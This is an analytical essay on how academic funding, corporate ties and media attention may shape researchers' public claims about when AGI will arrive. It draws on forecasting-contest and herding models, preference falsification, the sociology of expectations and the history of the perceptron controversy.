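# How Academic Funding and Media Incentives Shape Researchers' Public Statements about AGI

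## The claims, the rewards and the problem of telling belief from incentive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. AI researchers disagree in public about whether it is near, and a good part of the argument is about researchers' motives. Sceptics in universities suspect that company researchers promise AGI because it attracts investment. The same suspicion can apply to professors, who depend on grants, colleagues and journalists. Any of these could reward them for dismissing AGI or for announcing it.

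Accusations like these allege an incentive effect, which is a change in what a researcher says caused by a reward or penalty for saying it. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this effect for statements about AGI. Much of the relevant evidence comes from AI research in general or from other sciences, especially medicine, and may not apply to them.

### Four positions on AGI

Many researchers would dispute the definition above, which falls in the middle of the range. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and long-term memory, worth 10% each. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable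 work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would accept a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI came with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

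So a person can go from "AGI is decades off" to "AGI is here" without learning anything new about the machines, just by picking up a different yardstick. A reward could influence that choice as well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), argue that looser definitions came in "in parallel with" growing commercial incentives. (In parallel with is weaker than because of.)

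A near-term AGI claim is a public statement that AGI already exists or will arrive within about ten years. People take roughly four positions on such claims: they make them and welcome AGI, make them and do not welcome it, reject them but think the question makes sense, or reject them and think it does not.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI is near and welcomes it. Earlier in 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported, and in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. It is not hard to see who rewards this: such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware, as Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, pointed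 out. Academics can collect too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes, and they did so in *Nature*, at the journal's invitation, which is about as much prestige as an opinion piece can earn. (They are an awkward fit for "welcome", since they find the moment concerning as well as remarkable.)

Others think powerful AI may be near and fear it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, are the best-known academics to warn of its dangers. Journalists like warnings from eminent scientists. Philanthropists who worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, have little reason to fund researchers who think the problem can wait a century.

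Others think AGI is distant, or at least that current methods will not lead to it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models, which means improving them by applying existing methods with more computing power and data, would not produce human-level AI. His claim is about a method and gives no date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has said similar things for over two decades. He gave a keynote on the subject at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, and he has a newsletter. Skeptics can gain press coverage because reporters who quote Brockman need an opposing view. A researcher with a rival method also gains if funders come to believe that scaling will stall.

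The remaining position is that AGI is too ill-defined to forecast. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, decline to define the term and want the field to pursue several specific goals instead. They use the term "goal lottery" for when incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit. Their example is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation but, they argue, poorly reflect how models perform in real use. Their own remedy includes a bigger role for other disciplines in setting AI's goals, which would benefit scholars in those disciplines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a table of rival definitions and proposes a new target, and whoever coins a successful term is cited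 for years. The position is not held only by the industry's critics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

That every position has a paymaster somewhere tells us nothing yet about why any particular person holds it.

### How an academic AI researcher gets paid

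Many US universities pay computer science professors for nine months of the year and leave them to raise the other three months' salary from research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds a significant portion of computer science research, will normally budget for only two of those months, according to Caltech's 2016 *NSF 2-Month Limitation on Salary Frequently Asked Questions*. Two months' pay on top of nine is about 18% of the resulting income. That is a significant amount, but a professor who never wins another grant still has the other 82%. NSF's rules, which the University of Akron reproduces, treat research during the term as work the university has already paid for.

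Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) are more exposed because their pay depends largely on grants, as Fortune (2025) reported of one AI professor's lab. A professor who loses a grant keeps the job but may lose the students and postdocs who work in the lab. Junior professors are also exposed, because after some years the university decides whether to keep them permanently, based on their papers, citations, grants and letters from senior colleagues. This gives them a strong reason to avoid expressing whichever views of AGI those colleagues find foolish.

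Public money has also become less predictable. Federal agencies began reviewing their grants in 2025 to comply with presidential orders, and a dean at Georgia Tech said some doctoral students wondered whether they could still pursue their thesis topics. Outside AI, researchers have faced more direct pressure over their wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump’s funding cuts* (2026) describes Christine Stawitz, who left the federal ocean agency after it asked her to remove references to climate change from its websites. She worked for the government rather than a university, though, and nobody seems to have asked AI professors to remove references to AGI. Academics have defended their budgets by pointing to AI's economic value. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago traced ChatGPT back to NSF-funded research and quoted a projection that such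 technology could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. They made no claim about AGI, but the incentive to present AI as momentous is clear, because that makes it easier to ask for money.

Gifts are one of the two main ways companies pay academics. Google gave 50 assistant professors at 27 American universities $100,000 each in unrestricted funding, and its own engineers and researchers chose the recipients. Some grants in its broader programme of academic awards carry no legal requirements after payment, but reviewers score proposals partly on how well they fit Google's research interests. Any condition therefore applies before the award is made, and to the research topic rather than the researcher's opinions.

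The other is the joint appointment, which puts the professor on the company's payroll. Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, interviewed senior academics, industry figures and officials about these appointments. Professors had traditionally consulted for a day a week and over the summer. By 2019 it was common for them to split their time evenly between company and university, and some spent four days a week at the company and one at the university. Some signed employee contracts with non-disclosure terms. Patel and colleagues had no systematic counts, but they noted that when such a professor speaks at an academic event, the audience may not know whether the professor is speaking for the company or as an independent scholar.

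Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that over a third of those from 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. They treat an academic's company affiliation as a conflict of interest by definition. A conflict of interest is a stake that could influence a researcher's judgement, and Bosten and Kleinberg note that having one does not mean acting on it.

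Philanthropic grants reach professors through offices that few outsiders know about. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) comes from a unit that matches private funders with the university's researchers, and it advertises $500,000 to $3 million for work on AI in science. The funder is Google.org, Google's charitable arm, so company money and philanthropy are not clearly separate here.

University press offices don't pay researchers, but they choose which findings the university promotes. After Chen and colleagues published in *Nature*, Erika Johnson wrote an article for the University of California that gave their conclusion, that AGI has already arrived, in its first paragraph. The article ends with Chen crediting the university's institutional structure for the collaboration. This isn't improper, but it gives an academic with a bold claim free professional publicity. *Exaggerations and Caveats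 in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier evidence that many exaggerations in health news were already in university press releases that the scientists had approved. The exaggerated releases did not get more coverage.

### What attention buys, and what it costs

The best-documented benefit of visibility in AI is citations. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared over 8,000 papers that social media influencers had shared between December 2018 and October 2023 with a control group matched on nine characteristics. The shared papers had median citation counts two to three times as high. Influencers may choose papers that would have been cited more anyway, for reasons the nine characteristics don't capture. The study also looked at shared papers rather than public statements about AGI. Still, citations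 feed into promotion, so researchers have reason to want this kind of attention.

Other benefits of being well known are plausible but hard to measure. Conference organisers invite people they have heard of, students apply to labs they recognise, legislators' staff looking for a witness start with whoever was in the newspaper, and publishers want authors with an audience. Researchers can gain these benefits by confidently predicting AGI or by dismissing it. Those who honestly think it might arrive in fifteen to sixty years, depending on the definition, probably benefit least.

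The reputational risk of talking about AGI has varied by decade. Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a label for research, told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. That was during an AI winter, a period when funding and interest fall sharply after disappointed expectations. In March 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, said that talk of super-AI still set off an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. Sceptics risk their reputations too. The R&D World article that quoted Marcus at length also called him one of the field's most devoted curmudgeons.

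### Why a gap in opinion proves so little

Company leaders claim that AGI is near far more readily than academics do, and most academics in one 2025 survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. In an article for the news agency AFP on 28 March 2025, Barfield asked two academics about this gap, and they gave different explanations.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, explained it by incentives. Businesses have made big investments, he said, "and they have to pay off". He thought even the warnings served this purpose, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to run makes everyone else dependent on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the gap may simply reflect where people choose to work, since those who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is investing heavily in them. That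 is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises because people with different beliefs choose, or are chosen for, different jobs, grants or interviews.

Neither man offered data, and each has a professional stake. Kersting is an academic who doubts that computers will match human intelligence any time soon, and Ó hÉigeartaigh heads a programme that studies AI's future. Salvaggio, a firm critic of AGI talk, lends some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account by describing the same mechanism, a filter that "sorts believers from unbelievers" among those who go to work on AGI, though he is complaining about who gets excluded.

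Selection alone could produce a large gap between industry and academia, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon. If 60% of these believers and 20% of the other 700 join companies, the companies employ 180 believers and 140 others, so 56% of their researchers are believers. The remaining 680 researchers stay at universities, and 120 of them, or 18%, are believers. A survey would show a gap of 38 percentage points, even though no one had changed what they said or felt pressure to do so.

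The same invented survey results could also arise if belief played no part in who takes which job. In that case, 30% of each group would expect AGI soon, or 96 people in the companies and 204 in the universities. If 84 doubters in companies then claimed to expect AGI soon, and 84 believers in universities hid their belief, the survey results would again be 180 of 320 and 120 of 680. This time, 168 people would be engaged in preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure. Because the published percentages would be identical, no survey of this kind, however large, could distinguish the two cases. That would require knowing what people said before they changed jobs, or what they say when no one can trace their answers.

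A third possibility is that the groups know different things. Company researchers use models months before the public does and have computers that universities cannot afford. Sullivan and Goetzel (2026), of the consultancy BCG, compare the largest academic computing commitment in American history, $457 million over ten years, with what one big cloud company spends in weeks. If the unreleased models are impressive, their builders have good reason to expect more, though working so closely with the models may also distort their judgment. Academics may know more about how earlier promises in the field turned out.

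In practice, these explanations overlap. An optimist might join a company, see things there that make her more optimistic, acquire shares, and spend her days among people who agree with her. After three years, she may sincerely expect AGI by 2030 without knowing how much her shares influenced that belief. Incentives can therefore affect what researchers say without anyone lying. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) makes the point that conflicts of interest often influence researchers without their awareness, even when they are confident of their own integrity.

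An incentive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Someone who sells umbrellas may be right that it will rain. But the incentive does change how much the claim counts as evidence. If an executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near whether or not it is, the announcement carries no information, and a listener should keep her previous belief rather than conclude that the claim is false. The same applies to a professor whose colleagues would applaud a dismissal of AGI whether or not it is near. In both cases, the listener has to examine the AI systems themselves.

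As of late 2026, AI systems are much stronger than the ones Barfield's academics had in mind. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A researcher who has changed position since March 2025 may have been influenced by a new source of funding or by the new results.

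## What economic and sociological theory predicts

Economists have studied for decades why professional forecasters of growth or interest rates sometimes publish numbers they don't believe. A forecaster who wants attention has reason to depart from the consensus, while one who fears looking foolish has reason to stay close to it. Predicting how incentives affect researchers' statements about AGI therefore requires knowing which incentives they face. Economists have tested these models on economic and financial forecasts, which can eventually be checked against outcomes, but most AGI forecasts can't yet be checked that way.

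### Forecasting as a contest for attention

Business magazines print dozens of forecasts of next year's growth, and a year later they profile whoever came closest. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models this contest. In the model, every forecaster knows the same probabilities and what the others are forecasting. Those who turn out to be right split the publicity, and the rest get none. A forecaster who cares only about publicity therefore looks for a reasonably likely outcome that few rivals have predicted.

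Suppose 100 commentators all believe that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years and a 30% chance of arriving later. Those who name the right period will share 100 units of attention equally. If everyone names the middle period, each person has a 50% chance of getting 1 unit, or 0.5 units on average. Anyone who switches alone to the earliest period has a 20% chance of getting all 100 units, or 20 on average. So people switch, and they stop only at an equilibrium, where no one can gain by switching alone.

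In this equilibrium, 20 commentators name the earliest period, 50 the middle one and 30 the latest. Someone in the early group has a 20% chance of getting a twentieth of the attention, or 5 units. Someone in the middle group has a 50% chance of getting 2 units, and someone in the late group has a 30% chance of getting 3.33, so everyone expects 1 unit on average. Half of the commentators publicly name a period that they do not think is most likely. A newspaper reader would see a three-way dispute, even though the commentators all agree on the probabilities. Their public answers are still informative as a group, because the share of commentators naming each period matches the probability they all assign to it.

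Now suppose that anyone who names the earliest period loses 0.5 in reputation because colleagues scoff. If everyone expects the same net payoff, w, then 20/(w + 0.5) people name the earliest period, 50/w the middle one and 30/w the latest. These must add up to 100, so w is about 0.93 and the split becomes about 14, 54 and 32. The penalty removes six of the 20 early forecasts although no one's beliefs have changed, and a reader who takes the public answers as a guide will now underrate the chance that AGI is near.

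Most employers care about accuracy too. To capture this, Laster and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a forecaster's pay that grows with the square of the error. The number of people forecasting a value x is then

n(x) = P · f(x) / (k + r · x²)

where x is the distance from the average expectation, f(x) is the probability of that value, P is the value of the publicity and r is how heavily employers weigh accuracy against publicity. The remaining term, k, adjusts so that the total matches the number of forecasters. A larger r pulls people towards the middle. When employers differ, forecasters sort themselves, with those paid for accuracy in the centre and those paid for publicity at the edges. For AGI, r is probably close to zero almost everywhere. It is hard to think of a professor or an executive who took a pay cut over a wrong date.

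Laster and colleagues tested the sorting prediction on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organisations, mostly firms, gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, whose income depends on their reputation, deviated from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies, which forecast mainly for their own planning. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in the size of these deviations but less than 1% of the variation in their direction, and no major type of employer was reliably more pessimistic or optimistic than the others. People who accuse AGI forecasters of bias usually mean bias in direction, where a company's researchers predict AGI soon because that prediction benefits the company. Laster and colleagues cite an example of such bias in currency markets, where the economist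 Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer.

The 0.82 could also reflect a selection effect, because people with odd views about the economy may be more likely to set up on their own. Or the independents may have been worse at the job, since they made the largest errors.

A bigger difficulty in applying the model to AGI is that the magazine checks forecasts after a year, while AGI may take decades. In the invented example, forecasters who name the latest period wait at least 20 years for their reward. If they value attention that far off half as much as immediate attention, the number naming that period falls from 30 to about 18, and the others move to earlier dates. Forecasters also get much of the attention immediately, before anyone knows who was right. Laster and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "Rolodex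 hypothesis", named after the rotating card file in which journalists kept phone numbers. A reporter who needs an optimist calls someone who is always optimistic, whether or not that person has been right. Forecasters who depend on such calls should be consistently high or consistently low, but so should people who sincerely believe what they say, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

Giving everyone the same information is also unrealistic for AI, where some researchers have seen unreleased models. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, gave each forecaster some private evidence. An honest forecast then averages the common expectation and the private evidence, weighting each by its reliability. Say that the field expects AGI in 20 years, one researcher's own evidence points to 10, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 15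 years. In a winner-take-all contest with a great many entrants, she would publish about 13.8, because the equilibrium raises the weight on her own evidence from 0.5 to about 0.62. (Their model assumes bell curves, which dates for AGI surely don't follow, so only the direction matters here.)

The forecaster announces slightly less than 15 years, the value she thinks most likely, because her probability curve is flat at its peak and a small move barely lowers her chance of being right. The move also takes her further from the crowd around 20 years, so she would share a win with fewer people. An audience that understood this could work out her evidence from her forecast, if it knew how reliable that evidence was.

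### Safety in agreement

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) predicts the opposite. It shows that managers worried about their reputations can rationally copy one another and ignore their own information. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which he is. Able managers receive real information about the investment, and the others receive noise. Employers then judge both managers by what they chose and how it turned out.

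The model's key assumption is that able people tend to make the same mistakes, because they see parts of the same truth. If the two managers disagree, employers suspect that at least one of them was acting on noise. If they agree and are both wrong, the mistake looks like bad luck that anyone could have had. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame, and it gives the manager who decides second a reason to copy the first.

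Ottaviani and Sørensen's (2000) comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* showed that herding usually doesn't require the assumption that able people's errors are correlated. Suppose a reporter calls three professors in turn, each knowing the earlier answers, and public evidence makes "no AGI within ten years" 60% likely. Ana's private evidence points to no, so she says no. Ben's equally reliable evidence points to yes and cancels hers out, leaving him at 60% for no. He says no because that answer is more likely to make him look able. Carla learns nothing from Ben's answer, since he would have said no either way. She is therefore in the same position he was and also says no, whatever her own evidence. Even if a hundred professors agreed this way, their answers would reveal only Ana's private evidence.

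Ben answered honestly, because he does think "no" is more likely. But if he had told the reporter "60%, and my own evidence points the other way", Carla would have learned about that evidence. This kind of herding depends on people giving a bare yes or no, which is what reporters tend to ask for. It works the same way in the other direction, for example in a company where the first person to speak says AGI is close. If the public evidence had been evenly balanced, Ben would have been undecided, and the fear of disagreeing that Scharfstein and Stein describe would have tipped him towards Ana's answer.

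When people name dates instead of answering yes or no, concern for reputation can pull their forecasts towards the common view. In the earlier example, the researcher's evidence points to 10 years, while her field expects 20. She knows that the truth probably lies near 15 and that her audience will later judge her by how close her evidence was to it, so she wants to appear to have had evidence for 15. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, she can do this by publishing 17.5, the honest forecast of someone with that evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this shading can't last once the audience expects it. In equilibrium, forecasts become vague instead. In one such equilibrium, forecasters reveal only whether their evidence is above or below the common expectation, as in the familiar AGI forecast "sooner than most people think".

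Models of reputation differ on which forecasters should be bold. The incentive to stay near the common view depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from that view, because better information leads to forecasts further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that young forecasters should be cautious and older ones bold, and they cite several studies of economists and fund managers that fit. They also cite a model by Prendergast and Stole in which the young are bolder. In that model the audience never sees the outcome, which is roughly the situation with AGI. Boldness and caution in a doctoral student are therefore each consistent with some theory of reputation, so neither is much evidence that concern for reputation shaped what the student said.

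Contests and herding also produce different patterns of forecast error. In a contest, forecasts above the average tend to be too high, and those below it too low. Most studies of economic and financial forecasters find this pattern, which favours exaggeration over herding, though Keane and Runkle questioned whether the results were statistically reliable. Ehrbeck and Waldmann studied forecasts of US Treasury bill rates and found that when forecasters departed from the previous month's average, 56% to 79% of the departure was error.

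Overconfidence would produce the same pattern without any reward. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, offer some evidence that incentives matter: professional forecasters overreacted to their own information and underreacted to common information, but forecasts made without strategic incentives didn't show this bias. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* offers evidence against incentives as the cause. It reports that individual forecasters revise too much while the average forecast is revised too little, and that this also happens among forecasters who don't call themselves professionals and presumably have less to gain. Economists have decades of scored inflation forecasts and still can't settle whether ambition or overconfidence drives them, so reading interviews won't settle the question for AGI.

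### Keeping quiet

Preference falsification is about social pressure, whereas herding models are about information. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term, described it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) as a trade-off among getting the outcome one wants, being well thought of, and having the satisfaction of speaking one's mind. A single speaker rarely changes the outcome, so in practice people weigh their reputation against that satisfaction. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will.

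Small differences in thresholds can have large effects. Ten professors in one department might all privately expect AGI soon, but differ in how many colleagues must say so before they will. One needs none, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to nine. The first speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the professor who needed one colleague to speak first instead needs two, nobody follows the first, and the department appears to contain one outlier and nine sceptics, even though all ten still expect AGI soon. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them.

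Academics may therefore suddenly change what they say about AGI without suddenly changing what they think. One eminent researcher who states a private view publicly may make it easier for others to do the same. Inside a company, the people who keep quiet may instead be those who doubt the official timeline. Kuran's theory applies only where colleagues punish people for holding one view and where people can't easily tell how many others share their own. Someone determined to find suppressed belief can see it in any silence, so a fair test needs to compare anonymous answers with public ones. The NLP Community Metasurvey used meta-questions, which ask respondents to predict how others will answer. These can at least show whether researchers misjudge their colleagues' views.

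### Promises that create obligations

In all the models so far, a forecast has no effect on the outcome it predicts. Ottaviani and Sørensen state this assumption explicitly for their basic model, and they also assume that everyone can later observe the outcome. Neither assumption suits AGI. A confident prediction can attract money for computers that may make the prediction come true.

*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, surveys research on how expectations about a technology influence its development. In their account, when a researcher says that a technology will be possible, funders and firms who find this credible commit money, and others join in because they don't want to be left behind. The promise then becomes a requirement, so the researcher has to deliver, or at least show progress, and rivals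 have to explain why they aren't working on the same thing. If the results disappoint, the whole field can suffer something like an AI winter.

This cycle can run without dishonesty on either side. A grant officer wants to hear what a project could lead to, and a scientist who answers modestly loses the grant to one who answers boldly. After a few rounds, people in the field describe their work boldly as a matter of course. The theory has trouble explaining restraint. Researchers remember broken promises, and a field that has suffered from them may punish colleagues who make new promises.

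Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this tradition to AGI. Ordinary hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, fades quickly because people soon see whether the product works. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is so large and so far off that nobody can check it yet, so it can attract investment for years. He draws on earlier research suggesting that technologies with broad or vague uses survive disappointment better than narrow ones, because their promoters can rename the goal. He analyzes statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, which can show how promises are worded but not whether money caused anyone to make them. He also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. If he is wrong, some of the claims he calls hype were only made too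 early.

Vague terms make predictions even harder to check. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words such as "reasoning" and "introspection" that have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. A speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged. They add that she can do this sincerely, because she benefits whether or not she intends to mislead. "AGI" has many definitions, so anyone whose predicted date has passed can make a similar retreat. A forecasting contest needs a clear outcome to judge forecasts against, but people forecasting AGI can dispute what they were forecasting.

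### Certainty at one remove

The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he described a pattern he called the certainty trough. The people who produced the figures for the missiles' accuracy were fairly uncertain about them, because they knew how much judgement was involved. People who were committed to the programme but only used the figures were the most confident. Uncertainty rose again among outsiders who distrusted the programme or backed a rival technology, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work dips in the middle.

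This suggests that the people who train a company's AI models should be less certain than its executives, investors and enthusiastic customers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite the same finding in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey, to argue for scepticism towards people with political or financial stakes. However, the trough concerns certainty rather than optimism. An engineer who says AGI will arrive "somewhere between 2028 and 2060" is less certain than a salesman who says 2035, and may well be more worried that it will arrive soon. Testing for the trough requires comparing the widths of people's ranges, which is impossible with surveys that report only a median date.

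It is also unclear who counts as close to the technology. MacKenzie's engineers worked on missiles that already existed, but most of the argument about AGI concerns future systems. The people who train today's models know those models best, but an academic who has studied why earlier methods stalled may also be close in a relevant sense, and would be uncertain for different reasons.

### Two early tests on forecasts of AGI

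*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) found that forecasters' dates for human-level AI did not cluster just before their own expected deaths. This counts against a popular suspicion about AGI forecasters that has nothing to do with their employers. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed it as the "Maes-Garreau law", which says people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of public predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and compared the date with the forecaster's life expectancy wherever they could establish the forecaster's age.

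They found instead that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. A date 20 years off is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest a funder or an editor, but far enough away that few people will remember who predicted it. However, someone who honestly thinks the problem is hard but solvable might also say roughly 20 years, and the collection provides no way to tell the convenient predictions from the honest ones. It is also limited to people who chose to make a prediction in public.

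Around 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined how selection affects public predictions of when AI will arrive. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect nothing for a century, and editors have more reason to publish them. Public predictions should therefore be earlier than the opinions of the whole field. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, in which people answer because they were asked, and judged that the typical public prediction was earlier, but by less than a decade. This selection effect is small compared with the range of the predictions, which ran from a few years to more than a century. The comparison is imperfect, since people who expect AI soon may also be keener to fill in surveys about it.

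Both analyses cover forecasts made before large language models existed, when few people were interested in AGI and little money was attached to it. A bias of less than a decade also mattered less when typical forecasts were several decades long than it would now, when many are shorter than ten years. The 2012 result therefore doesn't show that today's forecasters are free of wishful thinking, particularly those who own shares whose value depends on when AGI arrives.

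### Predictions and what would count against them

| Theory | Academics | Company researchers | Media commentators | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for attention | Those who seek coverage take positions that few colleagues hold | Stay near the common view unless publicity is part of the job | Most scattered and most extreme | Commentators are no more extreme than equally informed people who get no publicity |
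| Reputational herding | Bunch around the views of respected colleagues | Bunch around the views of the company's leaders | Bunch when being wrong alone costs more than being ignored | Later speakers often contradict earlier ones, at some cost to themselves |
| Preference falsification | Hide whichever view colleagues penalise | Doubters of the company's timeline keep quiet | Little effect where audiences reward dissent | The same people give the same answers in public and anonymously |
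| Sociology of expectations | Promise more when applying for money, then plan work around the promise | Promise most when the company is raising money | Repeat and enlarge the promises | Promises stay the same whether or not money is at stake |
| Certainty trough | Those who build models are unsure; those who only use them are surer | Model builders are less certain than managers | Enthusiasts are surer than builders | Builders give narrower ranges than managers and users |

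## Historical records of promises and funding

The sociology of expectations predicts that researchers promise more when they are asking for money. The history of AI includes examples of this, but also of researchers who stopped mentioning the field's larger goals after earlier promises had annoyed funders. Nearly all of this history concerns AI as a whole. The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, although many researchers had been aiming to build machines with human abilities since the 1950s.

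### The perceptron and its rivals

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters in Washington a computer that learned, after about fifty tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed the method, which he called the perceptron, with money from the Office of Naval Research. The *New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine would eventually be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

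It is hard to say who was responsible for that sentence. Rosenblatt himself made large claims, including that perceptrons might one day make decisions and translate languages. But in a 1962 book he complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and that headlines about a Frankenstein monster did not inspire scientific confidence. By then other researchers were attacking his claims, so he had an incentive to blame the press.

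A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong output, a simple rule adjusts the weights. Some problems can't be solved with any weights, such as outputting yes only when exactly one of two lamps is lit. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then t must be at least 0, because the total is 0 when both lamps are off and the output should be no. Both a and b must be greater than t, because the output should be yes when either lamp is lit alone. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both lamps are lit.

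Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published this limitation and a series of harder ones in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their proofs cover machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the lamp problem, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be "sterile", but they had no proof.

The perceptron's critics also worked on a competing method, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to logical rules. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), supported this work. *The Perceptron's Fall*, an anonymous online history by KubeDojo, cites a Navy official, Marvin Denicoff, as saying that ARPA's support for symbolic AI exceeded his own office's support for Rosenblatt. If that is right, the critics already had the richer funder.

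*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) re-examines Minsky and Papert's proofs about neural networks and the arguments around them. It finds that the researchers closest to the problem had a good deal of room to interpret the results differently from the usual story, in which the proofs showed neural networks to be a dead end and researchers were right to give up on them. In Olazaran's view, that story took hold because symbolic AI had become an established approach with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people also rewrote the history.

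The order of events also counts against the usual story. Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) follows three groups of network researchers. Before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, and the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had turned to symbolic AI and robotics. Only Rosenblatt carried on, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. *Perceptrons* can't have caused the other two groups to leave, though it may well have discouraged anyone from coming back.

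Papert (1988) wrote that he was not "a neutral observer". He retold the popular history as a fairy tale in which artificial intelligence, a jealous sister, wants Lord DARPA's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill neural networks. He declined to plead guilty or innocent, but admitted to some hostility behind their book, partly because he and Minsky had thought that work on neural networks wasted money and researchers' effort.

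That is about the most direct admission in this history that competition for funds mattered. The theorems are true regardless of who paid for them, but the competition could have affected the decision to spend years proving them, and the guess about extra layers, which turned out to be wrong.

### The Lighthill report

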